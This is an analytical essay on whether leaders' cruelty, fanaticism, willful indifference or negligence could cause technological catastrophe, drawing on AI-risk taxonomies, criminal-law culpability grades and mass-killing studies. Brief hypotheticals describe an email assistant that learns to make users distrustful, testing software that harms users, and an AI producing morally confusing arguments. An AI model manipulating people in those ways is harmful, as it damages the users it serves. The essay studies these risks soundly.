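# Whether leaders' moral failures could cause technological catastrophe

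## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Some writers on catastrophic risk argue that a moral failure in the people who control a powerful technology could lead to disaster. A moral failure here means a blameworthy fault in how a decision-maker weighs harm to others, not a blameless mistake. Althaus and Baumann (2020) make one version of this argument in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They focus on rulers and company heads with cruel or callous personalities, and worry most about what such people might do with advanced AI.

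Other writers put more weight on circumstances. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that competition in building and using technology can push even well-intentioned and competent people into risky choices. Which explanation a society accepts will affect whether it tries to keep bad leaders out of office or change the rules under which everyone competes.

Here, "leaders" means people with final or near-final say over building, releasing or using a technology, such as heads of government and chief executives. "Catastrophe" means harm on the scale of a whole society or larger, up to human extinction.

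### Five chief executives

Suppose a company sells software that runs municipal water plants, and a flaw in the software poisons the water supply of several cities, killing many people. This story has five versions, which differ only in the chief executive's state of mind.

In one version she knew of the flaw and left it in because she wanted people to die. That is cruelty, the extreme form of malevolence, which is a lasting disposition to disregard other people's well-being or to want them harmed. (Psychologists measure malevolence through four "dark traits": Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism.)

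A different chief executive expected the software to cause deaths but shipped it anyway, because fixing it would have cost a year's sales. He had no wish to hurt anyone. His failing is willful indifference, which means going ahead with an action for profit, power or another goal while foreseeing serious harm and giving it little or no weight.

A fanatic running the same company could let the flaw stand because he believed the deaths would bring a better world nearer. That belief alone doesn't make someone a fanatic, since a wartime leader can conclude, with doubt and regret, that some deaths will prevent many more. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats conviction as fanatical only when it combines absolute certainty about facts and morals, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal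 violence.

The negligent executive did not want anyone to die, and she failed to foresee the deaths only because she skipped the tests that any responsible head of such a company would have ordered. The unlucky executive's error was blameless because he ordered every test that engineers knew how to run, and none of them revealed the flaw.

Criminal law has a similar ranking. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person acts purposely toward a result when causing it is his "conscious object", and knowingly when he is aware that his conduct is practically certain to cause it. He acts recklessly when he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently when he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from the conduct or care that the law expects of a person in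 his situation. The unlucky executive is cleared because a mistake of fact is a defense when it rules out the state of mind that the offense requires.

The four legal grades do not match the moral ones exactly. The cruel executive and the fanatic both act purposely, because the legal grades do not depend on motive. The indifferent executive acts knowingly if the deaths were practically certain and recklessly if they were only a serious risk, and a leader deciding about an untried technology will seldom be certain. An executive can also be reckless without being callous, since one who worries about the danger but releases the software anyway has still consciously disregarded the risk.

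Antill's *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* contrasts this ranking with the view, widespread among philosophers, that blame depends on how well a person's reasoning responds to reasons. Defining moral failure as a fault in weighing harm follows the philosophers' view. That definition covers the negligent executive if she skipped the tests because she gave little weight to the safety of strangers, but less clearly if she merely lacked the competence her job required.

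A moral failing can be a lasting trait or a single lapse, and the indifferent executive may be a generous friend and a devoted father. *What is malevolence?* counts failing to protect others' well-being among malevolent behaviors and says that the dark traits are compatible with moral convictions. A person can therefore be both callous and sincere, which makes the fanatic and the indifferent executive harder to tell apart in practice than in theory.

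People who write about AI often divide its risks more crudely, into "accident" and "misuse", which leaves no obvious place for willful indifference and negligence. Krueger (2023) objected to the pair on these grounds in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, and wrote in the discussion under the essay, "A known side-effect is not an accident." Some readers thought he was asking too much of the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Another reader, Evan R. Murphy, suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". In reply, Rob Bensinger worried that if critics locate the danger in recklessness, developers will examine their own thoughts, find nothing that feels reckless and conclude that the risk is low, when they should be studying the AI system.

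### Sorting disasters by what people expected and intended

*TASRA*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientists Critch and Russell, proposes a finer classification. It borrows its form from fault-tree analysis, in which safety engineers start with a failure they want to avoid and divide all its possible causes using a series of questions. *TASRA* starts with society-scale harm from AI, including harm to individuals if it is widespread enough, and divides the causes using five yes-or-no questions.

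1. Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for the technology? If not, the harm belongs under diffusion of responsibility. Their example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took over a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes.
2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, the harm was "bigger than expected", as when a company generates artificial hate speech to test its filters and the collection leaks.
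3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it was "worse than expected". In one of their stories an email assistant learns that nervous users accept more of its drafts, and over several years it makes a large part of the population distrustful.
4. Did they intend harm to anyone? If not, they foresaw the harm and let it happen as a side effect of some other goal. Critch and Russell call this willful indifference.
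5. Were they acting for a state? A "no" means criminal weaponization and a "yes" means state weaponization.

A leader's attitude is an explicit part of the questions about expectation and intent, but it also affects what the leader comes to expect in the first place. Critch and Russell say that creators who are unconcerned about moral consequences make all the earlier kinds of harm more likely, and they illustrate this with an invented company that carries on despite complaints from its own staff. Someone who does not care has little reason to look for danger, and so will sincerely expect less of it than a careful person would.

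The classification misses two distinctions that matter for assigning blame. It puts negligent and unlucky executives together under "worse than expected", because that category depends on what the creators expected, not what they should have expected. It also puts some executives who cared about the harm under "willful indifference". For example, an executive might foresee the deaths, agonize over them, and release the software because a rival was about to release something worse. His answers to all five questions would be the same as an indifferent executive's. None of the questions covers how much the harm weighed in the decision, which is what separates a moral failure from a tragic choice.

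An earlier decision tree, in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), deals more directly with motive. It covers a narrower danger, the release of an AI system that nobody could stop and that humanity would not survive. The last branch holds the cases in which developers release such a system voluntarily, for example out of indifference, malice or confusion. Confusion describes developers who would not normally threaten human welfare but have been persuaded by a morally confusing argument, possibly one produced by an AI system. This category can include decent people with a bad theory, who may do what a fanatic would do without being fanatics. Critch and Krueger treat competition separately, as a social condition that makes most of the other failures more likely.

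In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) consider only events that kill all or almost all humans. They first ask whether an intent to kill lay behind the event and, if so, whether it belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. The intent need not be to kill everyone. In one scenario, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and withholds the vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most people die. Nobody at the company wanted that, but Critch and Tsimerman class the event as intentional by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer who also kills bystanders is guilty of murdering them too.

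The table places the five executives in each scheme. For the last column the poisoned water has to kill nearly everyone.

| Chief executive | Grade in criminal law | Type of societal-scale harm (2023) | Type of extinction event (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | Purposely | Criminal weaponization | Intentional |
| Fanatical | Purposely | Criminal weaponization | Intentional |
| Indifferent | Knowingly or recklessly | Willful indifference | Unintentional |
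| Negligent | Negligently | Worse than expected | Unintentional |
| Unlucky | None | Worse than expected | Unintentional |

The 2025 scheme therefore doesn't identify willful indifference, since it puts an executive who foresaw the deaths in the same category as one who could not have known. It does show that intent to kill and bad character are separate matters. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario for states, leaders program red lines into fleets of military drones, each violation sets off a deeper counterattack, and a leader who wants to reverse the process looks weak to his own citizens. The states intend to kill, but much of the pressure to do so comes from the situation.

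### Fault and difference

An executive can be at fault without that fault having caused the disaster. A leader causes an outcome, in the difference-making sense, if another person in the same position would probably have prevented it. The rival explanation is a structural cause, which is a feature of the situation, such as competition or divided responsibility, that pushes most people in it toward the same decision.

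Zwetsloot and Dafoe drew this contrast with a thought experiment about changing one agent's behavior. People who think in terms of accident or misuse picture a single careless engineer or malicious user whose better behavior would have cut the risk significantly. A structural view assumes that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if that agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

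Their main example is a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. If one engineer had been replaced, the brake would probably still have been off. The effect of replacing the chief executive, or changing what he rewarded, is harder to predict, because pressure that engineers experience as part of the situation may come from a decision made by someone above them.

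A leader can be at fault without having changed the outcome, or the reverse. Suppose a rival of the indifferent executive was a week from selling the same cities software with the same flaw. The executive is as guilty as before, but his guilt explains very little, because the water would have been poisonous anyway. Now suppose the unlucky executive's predecessor delayed every product by a year out of habit. Under her, the flaw would have come to light, so he made a difference without being at fault. A leader's moral failure explains a disaster only when the failure itself made the difference.

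The answer also depends on whom the leader is compared with. The runner-up for the job is a more useful comparison than a saint, because a board or an electorate could actually have chosen the runner-up, and almost every leader makes a difference compared with a saint. Even then, most cases will involve a mixture of personal and structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* concedes that the category of "structural risk" has vague boundaries if it means risk in which structural causes are especially important.

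### The argument in four premises

With these terms the case against bad leaders comes down to four premises.

1. Some people have these failings.
2. Some of those people come to control dangerous technology.
3. Their failings change what they decide, so that a better person would have acted otherwise.
4. The checks on them do not reliably stop them.

Hardly anyone disputes that the failings exist, but people disagree about how many people are highly malevolent and how often they rise to power. Althaus and Baumann treat malevolence as a continuum. Slight Machiavellian or sadistic tendencies are common, while very few people would enjoy watching torture or would kill former friends to consolidate power. In later work, Althaus combines the two questions, arguing that people with worrying levels of malevolence are common enough, and likely enough to gain and keep power, to affect the long-term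 future.

The number of leaders matters as well as the proportion of bad ones. If one candidate in ten has a serious failing and five companies pick their chief executives independently, the chance that at least one company picks such a person is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. If a single release is enough to cause a catastrophe, the worst of the five may matter more than the average.

Structural explanations conflict with the premise about decisions, and the evidence for that premise is easy to misread. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians and journalists may see dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. If so, the link between bad character and bad outcomes will look stronger than it is.

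Checks come last because a bad leader does no catastrophic harm if a board, a court or a subordinate stops them in time. Critch and Russell think it is hard to change a company's course from within once the company is profiting from it, unless outsiders might expose the company or intervene.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who accept all four premises can still draw conclusions of very different strength. They may hold that moral failure could contribute to a catastrophe, that it accounts for a large share of the risk, or that it is the main thing to fix. A little algebra keeps these apart. Let *q* be the probability that a leader with a serious failing is in control, *b* the risk of catastrophe under such a leader, and *d* the risk under a decent leader in the same position. The total risk is

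$$R = qb + (1-q)d$$

and the share of it that would vanish if a decent person took the place of every bad one is

$$S = \frac{q(b-d)}{R}$$

Moral failure contributes at least somewhat if *q* is above zero and *b* is larger than *d*. One well-documented case in which all four premises held would show that it has contributed in the past, and a sound account of the mechanism would make the claim credible for a technology that has not yet caused a catastrophe. Published work mostly claims no more than some contribution. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* reports the argument with the word "plausibly", and Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broad dangers such as great-power war "fairly weak".

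It is much harder to show that moral failure accounts for a large share of the risk. In an invented example, a bad leader is in control one time in ten, and the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent under him and 5 percent under a decent leader. The total risk is then 6.5 percent, and moral failure accounts for only 23 percent of it, even though the bad leader is four times as dangerous. If the risk under decent leaders is 1 percent, the share rises to about two thirds. The share therefore depends on the record of decent leaders as much as on that of bad ones, and a list of cruel rulers, however long, can't be used to estimate the risk under decent leaders. The evidence has to come from cases in which the leader changed but the situation did not, or from disasters and near-disasters under people nobody considers cruel or callous.

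A reply to critics of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes a claim of roughly this strength. It argues that the values of whoever holds power matter most, and that the same imbalance of power brought peace under liberal democratic norms and genocide under fanatical ideology. The reply also grants that no single factor fully explains any historical atrocity. Comparing two outcomes cannot by itself separate the effect of values from the effects of other differences between the societies.

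The claim that moral failure is the main thing to fix also requires evidence about remedies. On the first set of invented figures, screening that halved the proportion of bad leaders would cut the total risk from 6.5 to 5.75 percent, while a safety rule that halved the danger under every leader would cut it to 3.25 percent. But a cheap and accurate screen might be worth having even if moral failure made up a small part of the risk, and a strict rule that nobody can enforce would achieve nothing. The evidence would need to show that people can detect the failings in time, that replacement leaders would not yield to the same pressures, and that the same effort would do less good elsewhere.

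Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect the pressures of a situation to outweigh individual character in many cases. They argue that when a situation pushes people toward risky action, coordinating a change in everyone's behavior is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. Althaus and Baumann think that keeping malevolent people from power is likely valuable, but they accept that many wars and atrocities would happen without such people.

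## Cruelty and fanaticism in people with great power

Althaus and Baumann begin their case against malevolent rulers with four dark traits from personality psychology. A Machiavellian person manipulates and deceives others for his own ends and wants power or money above most other things. A narcissist overestimates his own importance and craves admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness, callousness, impulsive and antisocial behavior, and a lack of guilt. A sadist enjoys other people's pain, and according to experiments cited in *What is malevolence?*, the pain must be real to satisfy him.

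People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others, and low on honesty, humility and altruism. In 2018 the psychologist Moshagen and colleagues proposed that the overlap comes from a common core, which they named the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. D resembles *g*, the general factor of intelligence, which psychologists inferred because people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. Such a factor is a statistical summary and does not show that a single mental mechanism produces all four traits. But if D holds up, seeing one dark trait in a candidate for office is a reason to suspect the others. The traits also seem fairly stable through life, and Althaus and Baumann know of no established treatment for them.

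Althaus and Baumann draw their historical evidence mainly from Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin repeatedly turned on old comrades, gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. Torturers in China often followed Mao's own directions, and he enjoyed watching. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler had the plotters hanged from piano wire and their deaths filmed. All three men put enormous resources into their personality cults, which Althaus and Baumann take as a sign of narcissism.

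Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The story that Hitler had the film shown repeatedly comes from Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and Althaus and Baumann cite only one biography for the claim that Mao enjoyed torture. Personality cults also help dictators rule, so a dictator might build one without being especially vain.

A list of cruel rulers who did great harm needs a comparison group. Althaus and Baumann suggest some autocrats who enacted relatively beneficial policies, including Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius. Their Soviet comparison is more informative, because Khrushchev and Gorbachev governed the same state as Stalin and broadly shared his Marxism-Leninism, yet caused much less harm. But the situation had changed as well as the leader, since Khrushchev took over a country where Stalin had already destroyed the opposition.

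### From a malevolent ruler to a catastrophe

War is the most familiar way such a ruler could endanger a whole society. Althaus and Baumann cite a 2014 study by Gallagher and Allen, who found that US presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force.

A second danger is that malevolent people seem readier to make threats and less interested in bargaining peacefully, so a dispute involving such a ruler is more likely to escalate. Part of the evidence is that employees with dark traits more often use "hard tactics" at work, such as threatening punishment. If the other side does not give in to a threat, the ruler has to back down in public or carry it out.

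Psychopathy in particular is associated with extreme risk-taking, which could be fatal in a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Recklessness can also be dangerous when there is no enemy. In a project to build very powerful AI, Althaus and Baumann expect a malevolent leader to be more likely to ignore warning signs and skip precautions.

Althaus and Baumann's most speculative scenario is permanent rule. Every dictator so far has died, but if technology could extend life indefinitely or copy a mind into a computer, a ruler with obedient AI might never have a successor. They count this as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies, because it would rule out any better future and leave nobody able to restrain the ruler's cruelty.

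Althaus and Baumann are only "somewhat confident" that malevolent rulers worsen war, extremism, reckless decisions and corruption, and they call the evidence "fairly weak". Much of the data comes from offenders, employees and people filling in questionnaires, and someone who bullies colleagues may behave more carefully toward a nuclear power that can retaliate. Effects over centuries are even harder to establish. Althaus and Baumann note that World War II, for all its horror, may have made the world more stable by leading to the United Nations.

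### Why self-control makes a cruel person more dangerous

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a common clinical measure, has 20 items in two groups. One covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt. The other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals. Althaus and Baumann think that a person who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than one who scores high on both, because he can plan, wait and control his temper. The two sets of features tend to occur together, which makes this combination less common. *What is malevolence?* describes this as somewhat reassuring, since impulsive people are badly equipped to win and keep power.

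Researchers know little about callous people who are patient and calculating, because they have few chances to study them. Clinicians usually diagnose people who have sought help for severe problems or been forced into treatment after a crime, and many studies of psychopaths use prisoners. A callous person with good impulse control and no criminal convictions usually appears in neither group.

He also has every reason to hide. Many dictators posed as selfless visionaries, and Althaus and Baumann point out how often experienced politicians have misjudged them. Chamberlain trusted Hitler. Churchill remarked on Chamberlain's mistake and added that he did not think he was wrong about Stalin. Truman, too, had the impression that Stalin would stand by his agreements. (Althaus and Baumann allow that statesmen may say such things to hold an alliance together.)

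This part of the argument is plausible but hard to test. If a destructive ruler shows no sign of dark traits, a defender of the theory can always reply that he hid them well. To prevent this, researchers would have to say in advance what private conduct would be evidence that such a ruler was not malevolent.

### Diagnosing historical figures

Hindsight can distort judgments of a ruler's character, and the only remedy Althaus and Baumann offer is more rigorous research, which they expect to be difficult. Opinions recorded before the atrocities would avoid this problem, but they conflict. According to Althaus and Baumann, some contemporaries thought Hitler, Stalin and Mao were obviously malevolent, while others saw them as benevolent, almost messianic figures. A supporter of the theory can attribute the favorable opinions to deception, while a skeptic can argue that the traits became obvious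 only after people knew about the killings.

Even if a ruler is accurately diagnosed as malevolent, the direction of cause remains unclear. His malevolence may be partly a result of his position, since power may make people crueler. Political collapse may also favor ruthless people, because those reluctant to murder or betray rivals are at a disadvantage, and it could cause atrocities in other ways too. Althaus and Baumann accept both points but reply that behavior depends on character as well as circumstances. Psychopathy strongly predicts homicide, including planned homicide, so they argue it would be odd if such traits played no part in killing on a larger scale. The comparison with murder supports some role for character, but a murderer can act alone, while a ruler needs thousands of people to carry out his orders, most of whom are not psychopaths.

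Althaus and Baumann concede that fascism, violent communism and fundamentalist religion have plausibly had "a much bigger impact on history" than individuals' personalities. One of their reasons for studying personality anyway is that tens of millions of people already work against dangerous ideologies or for political stability. That is a reason to direct new effort elsewhere, but it isn't evidence about what caused past atrocities.

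Surveys link dark traits to political extremism and to support for political violence. Althaus and Baumann suspect that the traits mostly come first, because personality changes less easily than belief. A malevolent ruler can also make a doctrine worse, as they think happened with Stalinism, Maoism and Juche, the official ideology of North Korea. If so, some of the harm that historians attribute to ideology would be due to the character of the people who shaped it.

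### Fanaticism as a rival explanation

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), Althaus and several co-authors distinguish fanatics from malevolent people partly by their willingness to sacrifice themselves. Many fanatics would die for their cause, while malevolent people are generally self-centered. Some fanatics commit horrific acts out of sincere moral conviction and do not have strong dark traits. Fanatics' followers are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty, mixed with careerists and conformists.

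Fanatics could cause a catastrophe in a different way from the malevolent rulers Althaus and Baumann described. Their certainty makes them overestimate their chances, as when ISIS went to war in 2014 with perhaps $2 billion against a coalition that had American support. They also treat some values as sacred and see any compromise on them as treason. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that this helps explain why Japan's government fought on after losing its navy, its supply lines and Hiroshima. And because a fanatic believes his enemies deserve to suffer, they have good reason to believe his threats but little reason to trust his promises, so there is almost no basis for negotiation.

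*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* measures the harm fanaticism has done using 116 episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800, each with more than 100,000 deaths. These episodes killed 266 million people in total, 181 million of them in the ten worst. The paper finds that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of those ten, including the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. It attributes the other two, Leopold II's Congo and World War I, mainly to greed and to competition between states, respectively.

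A second calculation covers only events with more than 500,000 deaths, which together killed 253 million people. Fanatical actors were responsible for 174 million of these deaths (69 percent) and non-fanatical actors for 40 million (16 percent). About 15 percent of the deaths fall in neither group.

### How the study classified deaths

Althaus and his co-authors sorted the killings by type of regime and by motive. They counted an event as fanatical if it involved totalitarian communism, fascist ethno-nationalism or religious fundamentalism, and called fanaticism a "major driver" if they judged it to be among the handful of most important causes. They say they are not historians and are unsure about many classifications. The ranking also depends on choices such as dividing World War II into three entries and not adjusting for world population. With that adjustment, the Napoleonic Wars would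 probably have entered the top ten, reducing the fanatical cases from eight to seven.

Althaus and his co-authors left out accidental famines because they wanted to know what powerful people aim for, which intentional killing reveals. They expect these aims to matter more as technology gives people greater control over events, whereas hunger and disease have already declined as technology has improved. They excluded the famines of British India, which killed 25 to 30 million people, and the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward, which killed about 30 million. They included the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because evidence suggests that Stalin deliberately made it worse. They applied the rule less strictly to the nineteenth century, counting deaths from hunger and disease in the Taiping Rebellion, the Dungan Revolt and the Congo because records were poor.

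Adding both famines and treating neither as fanatical would lower the fanatical share from 69 to about 56 percent, or to about 66 percent if the Chinese famine counted as fanatical. Excluding the famines matters more for comparing kinds of moral failure, because it removes many of the deaths that careless or indifferent rulers might have caused. The figures therefore can't show whether fanaticism has killed more people than indifference.

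Estimates of the deaths vary widely. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, estimates that mass killings have killed between 80 million and 200 million people since 1900. Althaus and his co-authors' argument holds even if the estimates are quite inaccurate, because World War II, Stalin's Soviet Union, Mao's China and the Taiping Rebellion together almost certainly killed more than 100 million people, and fanaticism clearly played a part in all four.

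It is harder to say how large a part fanaticism played. Fanatical actors were responsible for 69 percent of the deaths, but some of those people would have died under non-fanatical rulers too. The label "fanatical" is also applied to a whole event or regime, so a killing that Stalin ordered out of fear for his own position counts the same as one he ordered out of belief. And fanaticism nearly always occurred together with unchecked power. Of the 174 million deaths, 138 million occurred under totalitarian regimes, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the beliefs from the effect of the absence of opposition.

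Althaus and his co-authors answer that the beliefs came first. Hitler set out his racial doctrine and his approval of violence in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took office, and Lenin was calling for a war of extermination in 1906. They also compare the two Koreas, which separated in the middle of the twentieth century. The South is now more than 20 times as wealthy as the North. Some scholars attribute that gap to institutions, but Althaus and his co-authors reply that Kim Il-sung's ideology helped to create the North's institutions. The dates show that these men held their views before they had power, but not how many people with similar views never came near power, or what the same men would have done in office if a working court and parliament had constrained them.

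The same difficulty arises in choosing between fanaticism and malevolence. According to the study, leaders of fanatical movements, such as Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot, almost always have strong dark traits. If the two failings nearly always occur together in leaders, counting deaths cannot separate their effects.

The historical record also does not translate directly into present odds. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies only three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern today: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its economic output.

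### Conquest without hatred

One reader of the fanaticism study objected in the comments that the Mongols did not think their enemies evil and simply wanted an empire, so a magic wand that abolished fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. The researchers replied by quoting a historical account that Genghis Khan and his followers came to believe he had divine grace, and treated anyone who denied his right to rule the world as an enemy. They added that a wand that might have prevented eight of the ten worst recent atrocities would still be worth having.

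The reader found the point about divine grace weak because the early Mongol Empire tolerated many religions. He thought ideology often accompanies conquests that would have happened without it. In his view, Germany had grievances after World War I regardless of ideology, and European colonizers would have taken land for material reasons. He was willing to blame ideology for the Great Purge, Stalin's mass arrests and executions of the 1930s, because the purge was useless even to the state that carried it out.

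*Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) combines the two views. Eswaran's model assumes that groups commit atrocities to gain territory, and that a sense of "us" against "them" adds to this motive. In data for 1800 to 2020, he finds that religion, ethnicity and political ideology are all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. These associations could also arise if leaders bent on conquest used whatever identity would rally their followers.

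The reader's own explanation was an imbalance of power, since the Mongols had an unusually effective way of fighting and the colonizers had better weapons than the people they attacked. He was not persuaded by the reply that the values of the powerful matter most, because nobody can guarantee that a benevolent power will stay benevolent. He would rather spread power widely enough for the weaker side to defend itself. Althaus and his co-authors see a danger in that too, because costly wars become more likely when several states are about equally strong. On either view, a decent ruler with overwhelming power is still a risk, because his successor may be worse.

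### What the public says about eternal punishment

Some fanatics want their enemies to suffer as well as to lose. To measure how common this wish is, Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and analyzed the answers of the 1,084 who met their inclusion criteria. They asked participants, among other things, whether people should create hell if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.

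Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with the item about hell, chose "forever" as the proper length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves it. Between 11 and 14 percent met this standard in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion alone can't explain the pattern, because Britain and China both have atheist or agnostic majorities. Agreement with the item about hell also correlated with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37) and, weakly, with sadism (0.25).

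These figures come from a survey of the public and include no information about leaders. They may not represent even the public well, because the researchers excluded about two thirds of respondents, the online samples did not represent whole countries, and the questions may not have meant the same thing in every language. Many people also answered inconsistently. Agreeing with an abstract statement about hell in an online survey does not show that someone would create one. The survey does make it harder to assume that only a handful of people anywhere would approve of creating one, but it does not show how many of them could come to rule a country.

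### Two rulers with the same weapon

Cruelty and fanaticism are hard to separate in real rulers, and narcissism and sincere belief can support each other. *What is malevolence?* describes Stalin as probably high in dark traits and as a believer who repeatedly risked prison and death for communism. It also mentions Amy Carlson, a cult leader who usually believed she was a deity called Mother God but once broke down in tears before her followers and admitted she was an ordinary human being.

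A hypothetical case can separate cruelty from fanaticism. Suppose two rulers each control a weapon that could kill everyone in a neighboring country. One is gentle with his family, honest with his colleagues and distressed by the sight of pain. He is also certain that the neighbors are irredeemably evil and that a just world can begin only when they are gone. The other believes in nothing, finds speeches about a just world funny, and likes to watch people suffer.

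A fanatical ruler has a reason to use the weapon on the whole population, and the threat of retaliation may not deter him. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that interviews with failed suicide bombers suggest many of them believe literally in heaven and hell. A ruler who expects paradise has less to fear from a counterattack. Offers of money will not stop him either. Countries his doctrine does not target may be safe for a time, but fanatics tend to widen their list of enemies, as ISIS did when it murdered Muslims it judged insufficiently pious.

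The sadist has less use than the fanatic for a weapon that only kills, because dead people can't suffer. He also wants to live, so neighboring countries can deter him and perhaps bribe him. He is more likely to keep the weapon as a threat, so that other countries are too frightened to intervene while he tortures his own subjects. The fanatic is therefore more likely to cause mass death with such a weapon. A technology that could keep people alive and in pain would make the sadist far more dangerous, but Althaus and his co-authors would still worry more about the fanatic, because they expect his aims to be more systematic and ambitious.

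The case also shows that someone can be malevolent without having the traits psychologists use to measure malevolence. The fanatic would score low on a questionnaire about manipulation, vanity and pleasure in cruelty, yet he wants millions of people dead, which is malevolent in any ordinary sense of the word. He gives weight to the harm he would do, but counts it as a benefit. Asking his friends and colleagues about him might not help, because they have only ever seen him be kind.

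## Indifference to harm that was foreseen

Cruel and fanatical rulers have a reason to hurt people. An indifferent leader has none and will usually stop once the harm starts to damage his own interests, which makes him less dangerous in that respect. But indifferent leaders are probably much more common, because strong sadistic traits are rare and fanaticism requires a system of belief, while almost anyone can give too little weight to strangers who will suffer later and out of sight.

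Cruelty also costs money, since a ruler who tortures his opponents has to pay for guards and prisons. When harm is a by-product of something people want to buy, their purchases fund it, and the harm grows with the business. The fanaticism study's count of mass killings covered only deliberate killing, so the case for worrying more about indifference depends on this reasoning about incentives and on particular disasters.

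Critch and Russell illustrate willful indifference with a fictional company, X-corp. It uses automated "A/B testing", software that tries changes to a product and keeps those that attract more users. The software learns that X-corp grows faster when its users create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is properly checking whether users benefit, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of them brings in an outside non-profit to do an audit. The auditors can't make sense of the testing system, which no regulation requires X-corp to make intelligible, and they find no fault.

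Nobody at X-corp set out to harm users, and each postponement may have seemed reasonable at the time. How much the managers are to blame depends on what they suspected and why they didn't find out more.

### Recklessness, indifference and willful blindness

Criminal law treats taking a bad risk and not caring about the result as different states of mind. Whether a risk is reckless depends partly on the reason for taking it. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* points out that a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation for a good medical reason is not reckless.

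New York has a separate category, "depraved indifference", for killers who are as blameworthy as intentional murderers. In *People v Maldonado* (2014), a man fled the police through a busy part of Brooklyn in a stolen minivan, ran three red lights and killed a pedestrian. New York's highest court reduced his conviction from murder to manslaughter because he had repeatedly swerved to avoid cars and people. Judge Rivera wrote that a depravedly indifferent person "does not care how the risk turns out", and contrasted him with a drunk driver who went the wrong way along a highway for over two miles and seemed to steer toward oncoming headlights. A dissenting judge found the ruling far too lenient because the man had already narrowly missed one pedestrian and had sped up afterward.

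Willful indifference in a leader is broader than New York's concept of indifference, because it includes giving the harm some weight but far too little. The evidence is also harder to interpret, since a company can pay for safety work mainly to improve its reputation, while a driver who swerves during a chase has no such motive.

Willful blindness means arranging not to know. In the leading American case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a French company's deep fryer, choosing a model sold abroad that had no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him about the copying, and he found nothing. Under the Supreme Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Courts treat a person who meets both requirements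 as though he knew, but deliberate indifference to a known risk is not enough.

The *Model Penal Code* drops the second requirement. It treats a person as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Someone who sincerely believes there is no harm therefore does not meet this standard, even if the belief is convenient for him. X-corp's managers would be willfully blind under the Supreme Court's test if they strongly suspected harm and kept the testing system unintelligible so that no auditor could confirm it, but not if they merely kept putting off a review.

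Neither rule covers someone who knows he is taking a risk but never thinks about what could go wrong. He doesn't suspect any particular harm, so he can't be avoiding confirmation of it. Hannah Arendt wrote the best-known account of great harm done by a person who did not think.

### Arendt on Eichmann

Adolf Eichmann was the SS lieutenant colonel who organized the deportation of Europe's Jews to the death camps. Israel tried him in 1961 and hanged him. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt (1963) concluded that he had no motives beyond diligently advancing his own career. She noted that he had spent months explaining to a German-Jewish police interrogator why he had never risen above lieutenant colonel, hoping for sympathy. She called this "sheer thoughtlessness", which she distinguished from stupidity, and thought it could do more damage than all of humanity's evil instincts together.

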